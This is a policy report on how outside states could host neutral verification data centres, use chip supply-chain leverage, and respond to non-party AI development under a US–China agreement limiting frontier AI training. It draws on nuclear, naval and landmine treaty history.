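The most detailed role for an outside state is as host to what Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data centre. Both rivals would help to build and guard it, and it would run sensitive checks without showing either of them the other's data. Their report, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the components. Suppose an American laboratory wants to show China that a training run matched its declaration:

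1. American and Chinese inspectors check the hardware in the laboratory's own data centre. They install sensors that reveal tampering but not what the chips are computing.
2. During the run, the chips or special network devices calculate commitments to the code and data. China receives the commitments, and the laboratory keeps the files.
3. The laboratory later sends encrypted files to the shared centre. If the centre has no outside connection, couriers deliver the files and the decryption keys separately.
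4. Computers in the centre recalculate the commitments to confirm that these are the original files.
5. China supplies its tests. Both sides approve the code that will run, though China may keep some of the test content secret.
6. The centre runs the tests and releases only the agreed answer, such as whether the run complied.

The fifth step depends on confidential computing, a hardware feature that hides data from the people who operate the machine. Some AI chips, including the H100, already have it.

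The two sides would also have to agree on the delay between the second step and the third. The United States would prefer to wait until its secrets had lost some of their value, while China would prefer to find a breach quickly. A check that came a year late would defeat the main purpose of the reference case, which is to give warning of a new model.

### Would a third country be a good place for it?

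Each rival would worry about a data centre on the other's territory, because the host could monitor signals leaving the building, control who and what went in, and seize the site by force. Harack and colleagues therefore judge that a neutral host is "one of the best overall options".

Under the proposal, both rivals would have safeguards of their own in addition to the host's. Nothing could enter or leave the building without the consent of both, and each could reserve the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device inside. A wipe would interrupt an inspection, but it need not destroy the evidence permanently, because the inspected side should still have its files and the other side would still have the commitments to check them against.

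The chips are harder to agree on. Nobody can fully verify the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and companies such as Nvidia and Huawei guard their designs closely, so China and the United States might each suspect a hidden flaw in the other's chips. Harack and colleagues would surround untrusted chips with simpler devices that both sides can examine, which could control everything going in and out. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so American and Chinese engineers could make them together in an older factory. A third country might provide the factory and a laboratory where both sides test the finished devices at the same time, since whichever side tested last could otherwise tamper with them.

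Very little information would need to leave the building. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain only 125 bytes, so nobody could steal a large model through them. But even one answer can be sensitive. China would learn something useful by asking whether an American model can break into a particular kind of power station. So the two governments would have to agree on the questions as well as the machinery.

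Harack and colleagues argue that the host would gain little diplomatic or military power from the arrangement. But the host of a single centre could threaten to close it, so they suggest having several in different countries. They also consider much larger neutral centres where states would train and run their models. A state that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there, which would make its promise to comply more credible. The hosts of these larger centres would probably have more influence, because they would hold chips that both rivals needed.

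Security is the biggest unsolved problem. Harack and colleagues believe construction of the data centre could start immediately, but some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. No civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and this one would hold secrets from both superpowers. Disconnecting it from all networks would help, but it is unclear how the two sides would then monitor it from outside.

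### What works today

Most of these methods are still experimental. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the great majority needed years of research. Progress since then includes a pilot by the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a system for rerunning declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also reports that another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its failures and successes.

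| Method | What it checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Where declared chips are | Usable now if governments grant access |
| Assessors inside a laboratory | How a developer trains and tests models | In use at OpenAI, with limited access |
| Checks on exported chips | Location, users and uses | About a year away, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
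| Measuring supply current | Whether a chip is doing only permitted work | Experiment by Kimpson |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether records match the computation | Pilot at Amodo |
| Confidential computing | Rules and tests, without revealing the data | Available on some chips, but perhaps not secure against a hostile state |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Selected facts about a computation | Too expensive at scale |
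| Shared neutral data centre | Secret files against agreed rules | Proposal |

If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes this in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, though he stresses that he is not an expert. An outside state could help with such checks almost at once, because confirming that a building has no power takes much less skill than working out what 10,000 running chips are doing. The reference case needs the harder check because it lets the data centres keep running.

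### The institutes that already test models

Several countries already have government institutes that test AI models. The best known is the AI Security Institute in Britain, which would be outside a US–China agreement. Delo puts its budget at nearly $90 million a year, compared with $15 million for the main American testing centre. Asia Society counts at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in the subject, but none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. China may therefore have trouble finding an official counterpart for the British or American body.

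Britain, Singapore, Japan and others work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the renaming as a new focus on the science of measurement.

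The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test, a pilot, in November 2024. Members examined one model using two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their methods so that others could compare them. They then debugged the code and analysed the results together. The network reported that its main findings were about procedure, including how differences in method affect results, rather than the model's safety. These findings matter because in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, each side could blame an unwelcome result on the other's method. The Group of Scientific Experts also prepared for the test-ban treaty by agreeing on methods early.

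In July 2025, the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a later exercise on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it. According to the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), members studied leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI lists eight countries and the European Commission as participants, but not the United States or China.

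Verifying a treaty requires more than testing models. The institutes held their joint exercises among friendly governments to improve the tests, whereas a treaty verifier would have to assume that someone might be cheating. It would need to know that the model it was testing was the one the developer was using, that the developer had trained it as declared, and that there was no other model at another site. Testing experts cannot establish these things without access to data centres and chip records. Similarly, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that existing national rules depend partly on developers' self-reports and still need external oversight.

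National AI institutes could develop this capacity. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with such institutes work together on verification technology. The field is small but growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May on how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### Would Washington and Beijing accept an outsider?

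Some American officials doubt that any verification would work. In September, Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quoted David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, as saying of agreements with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". That is too pessimistic for a large training run, since inspectors could count chips today and better methods are in development. But Sacks is right that nobody could yet verify the whole reference case.

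A more specific objection is that no country is neutral between the United States and China. Britain has the strongest testing institute among the candidates, but it is an American ally and shares intelligence with Washington. China would remember that American spies used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence. Singapore has good relations with both powers and useful technical experience, but it depends on American chips, so the United States could put pressure on it. The countries with the most expertise may therefore not be the ones both sides trust.

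This matters less if the outsider has only a small job. An inspector who reports alone on whether China has cheated needs a lot of trust. A host whose site is watched by both American and Chinese guards needs less, as does a technician whose recording both sides can examine. The rivals could also divide the work, for example by using a British test on a site in Singapore with Brazilian observers. Britain also has the advantage of hardly being a competitor. Delo cites a Stanford University count of notable models released in 2025, with 59 from American developers and one from British developers. A verifier with fewer laboratories has less to gain from stealing secrets, though its allies might still want them.

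An additional inspector could also leak secrets. This risk is a strong argument against giving foreign experts free access to laboratories, but it applies less to some technical roles. Harack and colleagues describe a system that encrypts everything leaving a data centre with keys from both rivals, and mention that a neutral party could hold an additional key. Reading the files would then require every key, so the extra participant would make theft harder, but each keyholder could also block a legitimate inspection.

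Weak security is a harder problem. Few institutions can resist a sustained attack by the most capable states, and a small host would be an obvious target. American and Chinese specialists could protect a shared centre themselves, but they would have to reveal some of their defensive methods to each other. Public testing might help. Harack and colleagues suggest offering prizes to anyone who finds a flaw in the design, which would let researchers from many countries contribute without entering the building.

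The two powers may still prefer to leave other states out, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did with nuclear testing. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification at its centre because the parties do not trust each other (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Direct inspection seems simpler for counting chips, since each government would believe its own inspectors and the chips reveal fairly little. It is much less attractive for checking training records or running secret tests, because one side would have to bring its most valuable files into a building that the other controls. A third country could host this work instead.

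## Can the states that supply AI chips force restraint?

A neutral host or inspector needs an invitation from both rivals, but a supplier state already has leverage because both want its exports. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make the most advanced AI chips, or the machines, memory and materials needed to produce them. Any of these governments could slow the growth of AI computing by stopping exports, though it could not switch off the chips that developers already have. Supplier governments have restricted exports to China, usually at American request, but none is publicly known to have used chip exports to restrain AI development in the United States.

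### The chain, link by link

Chipmakers print circuit patterns onto silicon with lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make fairly advanced chips by printing the same layer several times. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) estimates that China will start large-scale production with its own immersion DUV machines in the mid 2030s and with its own EUV machines in the late 2030s.

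The estimate that China will produce chips commercially with its own EUV machines in the late 2030s is based on how long ASML took. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but commercial chip production with them began only in 2019. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that China completed a prototype in early 2025, so the same 13-year wait would end in 2038. The Chinese government's target for working chips is 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. These dates don't necessarily conflict with the estimate, because making one working chip is much easier than mass production. But ASML's history is a single case. China may get there sooner because its engineers are copying a design that they know works, some of them used to work for ASML, and AI can now do much of the engineering.

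China is further along with immersion DUV. According to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Shanghai company began limited production this summer and plans to make five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, though some critical parts still come from Japan. ASML makes about 130 a year. The bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing with such machines in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. That is sooner than Low and colleagues expect.

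The next link is fabrication. Taiwan's TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* gives Samsung's share as 5.9% and that of China's SMIC as 5.4%. Those figures cover every kind of chip. TSMC makes almost all AI processors, in only a couple of plants, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team.

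SMIC's best process is called 7-nanometre, a generation TSMC introduced in 2018. TSMC now produces 2-nanometre chips. SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei by using DUV machines at the limit of their capability, but only about 40% of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The United States would also need years to replace Taiwan. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and, even with its own engineers and methods, did not begin volume production there until late 2024.

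AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips that exchange data quickly with the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had 50% and 33% of HBM revenue in the second quarter, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. China's CXMT is at least one generation behind. It planned to begin limited production late this year, although only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable. It could reach mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. China will therefore probably replace memory sooner than other parts of the supply chain, at least with an older generation. The United States could turn to Micron, but Micron would have to expand several times over to replace the South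 Korean supply, and it makes most of its memory chips in Asia.

Japan's position is harder to express as one number because some of its products would take longer to replace than others. Its companies supply silicon wafers, equipment and most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Within about two years, South Korea had sharply reduced its imports of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, from Japan, but it kept buying Japanese photoresist. In China, local suppliers' share of the market for chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year, according to an estimate cited in the Hindustan Times article.

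Nvidia and other US companies design the large majority of AI chips, and American firms sell the main design software. Huawei also designs processors, but its main difficulty is getting enough of them manufactured.

### What a cut-off would do

Suppose a country's installed AI compute would normally double every year, and then deliveries of new chips stop completely. After *t* years, the country has this fraction of the compute it would otherwise have had:

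$$\frac{C_0}{C_0 \times 2^t} = \frac{1}{2^t}$$

That is half after one year and a quarter after two. If 5% of the chips also failed each year, the figure after two years would be about 23%.

The effect is slower if a supplier withholds machines instead of chips, because existing factories keep producing. Say the factories can add one unit of compute a year and, without new machines, never add more than that:

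| Years after the cut-off | Expected compute | Chip deliveries stop | Only machine sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Stopping sales of chipmaking machines takes three years to halve the expected compute, compared with one year for stopping chip deliveries. Better chip designs would lengthen the delay, because the same factories would get more computation out of each wafer, and stockpiled machines would lengthen it too. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

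Withdrawing maintenance would work faster than stopping machine sales. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing their machines. The factories might limit the damage by hiring ASML's local staff.

Training continues in every column of the table. After a total cut-off, a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips could still complete about a dozen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, or attempt one of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 289 days. Algorithms would also keep improving. If they halved the compute needed for a given result each year, after two years the same chips could achieve what would once have taken four times as many. A supplier could therefore delay much larger models, which might give governments time to negotiate, but it could not enforce a pause on training.

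### Counting chips from sales records

Suppliers could also help by sharing what they know. The supply chain is so narrow that monitors could follow each chip from the factory where it is made, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips.

Memory sales offer a simple check on how many AI processors developers declare. If a processor needs eight HBM stacks and Korean and American companies have sold 16 million stacks, nobody can have built more than two million such processors from them. Suppose developers have declared 1.9 million. The missing 100,000 could be faulty or waiting in a warehouse, but if they were in a secret cluster, they could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. Because an error of 5%, though small in business accounts, is large in an arms agreement, monitors would want to compare memory sales with TSMC's shipments and the processor companies' own deliveries.

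The records would cover American chips much better than Chinese ones. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, and SMIC doesn't have to tell anyone how many processors it produces. ASML's sales and service records could show how many machines each Chinese factory has. That would set only a very loose upper limit on the factory's AI chip output, because the same machines make chips for phones and cars. The United States could reasonably object to a system that counted nearly all of its chips and only estimated China's, so China would have to open its factories to inspectors as well.

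Withholding supplies can make it harder to collect information. More than 300 ASML machines operate in China, and the engineers who maintain them have a regular reason to enter the factories. If the Netherlands banned servicing, this access would end. Chinese factories would also buy more local equipment, and no foreign company would have records of it. A government that wants suppliers to help verify a future agreement should be wary of driving them out of China first.

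### What happened to nuclear supplier rules

Nuclear exporters have used similar leverage for half a century. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. The next year, seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and Japan, began meeting in London to agree on common rules. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published its guidelines in 1978. In 1992 its members agreed to export reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state accepted international inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

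India refused those inspections. The restrictions slowed its nuclear power programme but did not prevent it from building copies of the Canadian reactor design or testing weapons again in 1998. The United States under George W. Bush wanted India as a partner, partly as a counterweight to China, and agreed in 2005 to resume civil nuclear trade, which required an exception to the group's rules.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exception for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but they gave way in September 2008 after intense American lobbying. India received the exception without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons, though it repeated its promise not to test and put more of its civilian reactors under inspection. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, which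 also had nuclear weapons and no full inspections. China argued that an older contract allowed it to do so.

The small suppliers had a formal veto in 2008 but decided that the consequences of using it would be too serious, even though the dispute was only about a third country. The 1992 rule on full inspections never applied to the United States or Russia, because both were recognised nuclear powers. The group's record is evidence that suppliers can slow a country that the great powers want to slow, but it includes no example of suppliers restraining a great power.

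### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict China

Controls on chip equipment began with American requests. The United States started pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and the Dutch government withheld the export licence in 2019. No EUV machine has legally gone to China since.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. American equipment makers risked losing Chinese customers to foreign rivals, so the Biden administration needed its allies to match the rules. It reached an unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. Its rules applied to China without naming it, and exempted most friendly countries. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the most advanced immersion deep-ultraviolet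 lithography machines in September 2023, and extended the requirement to slightly older models a year later.

Both governments cited their own security concerns, and they probably had some, but the timing and coverage of their restrictions closely followed American policy. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* describes the repeated Dutch restrictions as coming after years of American pressure.

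The Dutch government is now resisting the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would stop toolmakers from selling or servicing most immersion DUV machines in China. If allies did not adopt matching rules by a deadline, which reports put at 150 days or eight months, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their companies. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters. He told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. In early December, Congress was deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

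Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China while asking allies to give up sales of older machines. Nvidia may sell its H200 processor there if it pays the US government 25% of the proceeds. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy researcher quoted in CEPA's *Pax Silica*, calls this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The exception for India was similar, because there too the country that had promoted the rule decided when to relax it.

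### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The United States has since organised many of the supplier states into Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to build supply chains for AI, chips and minerals that depend less on China. Seven countries signed at first. The Netherlands took part but did not sign until June 2026, when it was still lobbying against the MATCH Act, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU the same week. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counted 24 signatories in September, including Japan and South Korea.

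The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and mostly about investment. Signatories say they will work to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technology from undue foreign control and co-operate in enforcing their own policies. They also promise to try to give trusted partners access to every level of AI technology. The declaration sets no export quota, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says it is non-binding and introduces no new chip policy.

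Pax Silica doesn't mention restraint in AI development, and its American organisers want the opposite. Computable's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, has said the alliance wants assurance that AI laws will not become a straitjacket.

Membership in the American group might also discourage suppliers from organising separately. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August, which says that signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The letter was aimed at a rival Chinese organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover a group of chip suppliers that wanted to slow American AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Kazakhstan has joined both the American and the Chinese groups.

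### Has anyone restricted the United States?

States that supply other goods have forced some restraint. In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was resupplying Israel in a war. They ended the embargo in March 1974, after American diplomats had negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from part of the Sinai. The embargo made American diplomacy more urgent, but the United States remained committed to Israel and kept arming it.

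More recently, China introduced export controls in April and October 2025 on rare earths, which are used in electronics and magnets. Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026) describe this as turning its dominance into leverage. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the second set of controls for a year. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So a supplier can make the United States relax a policy on technology. But China is a superpower with a large economy and nuclear weapons, and it was asking for a limited concession on trade.

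If the Netherlands or Taiwan demanded that American companies stop training larger models, they would be asking for much more, and the US government would also see the demand as help for China. An equal cut-off of the United States and China would hurt the United States more. If TSMC and SK Hynix stopped supplying both countries, American developers would lose nearly all their new chips, while SMIC would go on making processors for Huawei. Suppliers have already denied China most of the best equipment, so they have less left to withhold from it.

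### How Washington and Beijing could retaliate

Each supplier also depends on the United States. ASML buys American components and software, and its EUV light sources come from a company it owns in San Diego. Xataka's *EEUU incorpora a Países Bajos a la alianza Pax Silica* notes that the MATCH Act would threaten ASML's access to American parts, software and customers. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department can control goods made abroad with American technology. Brookings adds that Washington could restrict processors and cloud services, impose tariffs, or use security relationships to pressure governments.

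Security guarantees are probably the strongest of these. The United States has troops in Japan and South Korea and leads NATO, which protects the Netherlands. Taiwan depends on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. It has the most important factories in the chain and would take the greatest risk by closing them to American customers.

Economic retaliation would hurt the United States too. If it stopped sending parts to ASML, TSMC would get fewer machines and Nvidia fewer chips. Brookings argues that this mutual dependence is a reason for restraint on all sides, and that middle powers should not use it to apply pressure. That is sensible advice for a government acting alone, but dependence can still support a refusal, as the Dutch are trying to show with the MATCH Act, because Washington has to consider how a dispute with ASML would affect American companies.

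China can retaliate by restricting minerals and market access. In October 2025 it blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company from its Chinese owner. European car makers ran short of basic chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order within weeks. South Korea is similarly vulnerable because Samsung and SK Hynix have some of their biggest plants in China. China's market gives it less power over ASML than before, as its share of the company's revenue fell from 33% in 2025 to 19% in the first nine months of 2026. The share is higher for Japan's Tokyo Electron.

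Retaliation would be much less likely if the United States and China had already agreed on a limit and both wanted suppliers to help enforce it. TSMC could then refuse to ship a processor until its buyer had registered it with the monitors, and SK Hynix could report its memory sales to them. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments would still need to change export and confidentiality laws.

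## What if a state outside the agreement builds frontier AI?

If the United States and China capped their training runs, a third state that already had enough chips and engineers could continue its own, and suppliers could not stop it. A party that expected to lose its lead to that state would have a reason to leave the agreement well before the state caught up.

A simple model shows how long a party could wait. Let *g* be the outsider's lag, measured in months of normal progress at the frontier. The outsider makes *r* months of progress each month, and the parties make *s* under the cap. If the outsider is moving faster, and a party needs *w* months to leave the agreement and resume, the party has to start leaving after this many months:

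$$t = \frac{g}{r-s} - w$$

Suppose an outsider is 12 months behind and moving at full speed, the cap halves the parties' progress, and leaving the agreement takes four months. The outsider would draw level after 24 months, so a party would have to start leaving after 20 to be out by then. If the agreement stopped progress completely, the party would have to start after only eight. A stricter agreement is therefore more exposed to outsiders. But if a shortage of chips kept the outsider at half speed or slower, it would never catch up with parties moving at half speed.

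### The naval escalator clauses

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and Britain worried about what they might build in the Mediterranean. The negotiators therefore added Article 21, soon known as the escalator clause. It let a party exceed its limits if new construction by a state outside these limits affected its security "in the opinion of that Party" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The party had to tell the other two what it would build and why, but did not need their agreement. The other two could then increase their own limits in proportion.

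Britain used the clause in July 1936, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of old ships due for scrapping on top of its 150,000-ton limit for destroyers. One reason, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), was that European states outside the limits had started or planned more than 70 submarines. The United States had no such problem in the Mediterranean, but it also decided to keep 40,000 extra tons. Japan kept 11,059 extra tons of destroyers and 15,598 of submarines, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

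Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the type of ship that the first party had named, so it did not obviously cover Japan's submarines. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that a British official nevertheless told the American ambassador he did not find the submarines very alarming. By December Britain was considering using the same clause to keep five old cruisers. The navy minister, Samuel Hoare, gave the worsening "general international situation" as the reason (Hansard (1936)). The clause was about new ships built by states outside the treaty, but each party judged for itself whether it applied.

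Britain, France and the United States signed a second, stricter treaty in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, and Italy did not sign. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if either country had not accepted it by April 1937. A cable in the U.S. State Department's records shows that Britain planned to ask Japan to accept the gun limit and to avoid building anything that would bring "the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan refused the gun limit, so it rose to 16 inches.

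NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the rule on tonnage, Article 25, which applied only if a state outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to say exactly how far it would depart from the treaty. The parties then had three months to consult and keep the departure as small as possible.

In early 1938, Time reported rumours that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its plans on 5 February, according to a chronology on ibiblio, and Japan refused to say. The trigger for exceeding the treaty's size limits required that an oversized ship exist, and the three governments had no proof of one. On 8 March, the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of such a ship (*The Secretary of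 State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938). Norman Davis, who had led the American negotiators in 1936, doubted that Washington could certify that one existed, according to a note by the diplomat Pierrepont Moffat. Davis preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, but that article only let a party change its building programme for the current year and left the size limits in place.

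Washington gave way and used Article 25. In a later cable, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed telling the other parties that Japan's silence left no alternative but to accept the reports. He also said the United States did not intend to set a new upper limit. But when the three months of consultation ended on 30 June, the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons. The British navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three governments could agree on (Hansard (1938)). Britain said it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being. France had said it would hold back unless another European power went over 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *Naval Force*.

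The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. It displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The three governments had treated secrecy as a sign of guilt, and American officials later made the same inference about Iraq but were wrong. Article 25 also worked as its drafters intended. The parties raised the limit by 29% instead of abandoning it, and Italy joined them that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The limit lasted until war broke out in 1939, too short a time to show whether it would have held.

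### Counting a rival's allies

Later nuclear treaties had no escalator clause, though the Soviet Union tried to create one. When the superpowers froze the number of their missile submarines in 1972, Moscow declared that it could add submarines if America's NATO allies built more than they already had or were building. The United States rejected this. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only 162 medium-range missiles in Europe, as many as Britain and France had. Washington refused again, partly because the offer would have left the United States with none. Moscow dropped the demand in 1986 and signed the INF Treaty the next year.

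British and French nuclear forces were too small to prevent agreement between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, so a few hundred British and French ones made little difference to the balance. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* explains that China also stayed outside the American and Soviet limits with forces too small to disturb them.

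China's missiles became a problem for the INF Treaty because China was not a member and was building many missiles in the prohibited range. The ban covered missiles without nuclear warheads too. An analyst quoted by SpaceWar claimed that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have broken the treaty if China had been a member. In 2007 the United States and Russia had jointly invited other countries to join, without success. *What the INF Treaty means for the U.S. and Europe* (Cameron, 2019) reports that when Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he said he would reconsider only if both Russia and China limited their forces.

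Russia's conduct was probably the larger cause of the US withdrawal. The Trump administration's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) justified the withdrawal by citing a banned missile that Russia had secretly developed and deployed. The Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* summarises critics' argument that the United States could counter China with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. China's missiles made the treaty less valuable to Washington, which therefore had less reason to save it.

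China had a more direct effect on the attempt to replace New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to that limit for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but the United States did not take up the offer. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said it was "impossible" to have real arms control without China. IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, another American official, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

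China was still far from the limit. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) cites estimates that China had at least 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year. At that rate it would not have 1,550 warheads of any kind until the mid-2030s. American officials were reacting to the trend and to the prospect of deterring two large nuclear powers at once. Russia had also stopped inspections and suspended its participation in New START in 2023, so the treaty was already in trouble for reasons unrelated to China.

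Russia wants the treaty to cover other outsiders too. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has said the priority is to bring in Britain and France as America's allies, and Putin mentioned both when he suspended New START (Woolf, 2023, *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control*). Each side wants the treaty to include the states that threaten it most, but those states have little reason to join. China was still resisting a three-way treaty in mid-November (Outlook India, 2026, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*). A few days later in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed that they needed to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but this statement of principle set no limits.

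### The landmine ban

Five European states recently left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the military threat from Russia, which never joined the ban and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be members in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

Finland and Poland joined the convention in 2012 knowing that Russia had never been a member. They decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A state outside an agreement can therefore give members a reason to leave without changing its legal position or building anything new. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat from Russia did not make leaving inevitable.

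The convention's exit rule may have encouraged these states to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and if the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A government that waited until it needed mines would withdraw too late to use them. An AI agreement that forbade withdrawal during a crisis could likewise lead nervous parties to leave before one began.

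### How an outsider could weaken an AI agreement

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has listed the ways non-parties could weaken such a halt. Most obviously, an outside state could train a dangerous model itself. It might speed up if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Parties that doubted they could stop that state might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

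A party could also secretly move prohibited research to an outside state. The possibility alone could damage the agreement, because neither rival could be sure that an outside state's project didn't belong to the other. China might suspect that a large British training run was really American, much as Moscow counted British missiles as part of the American threat.

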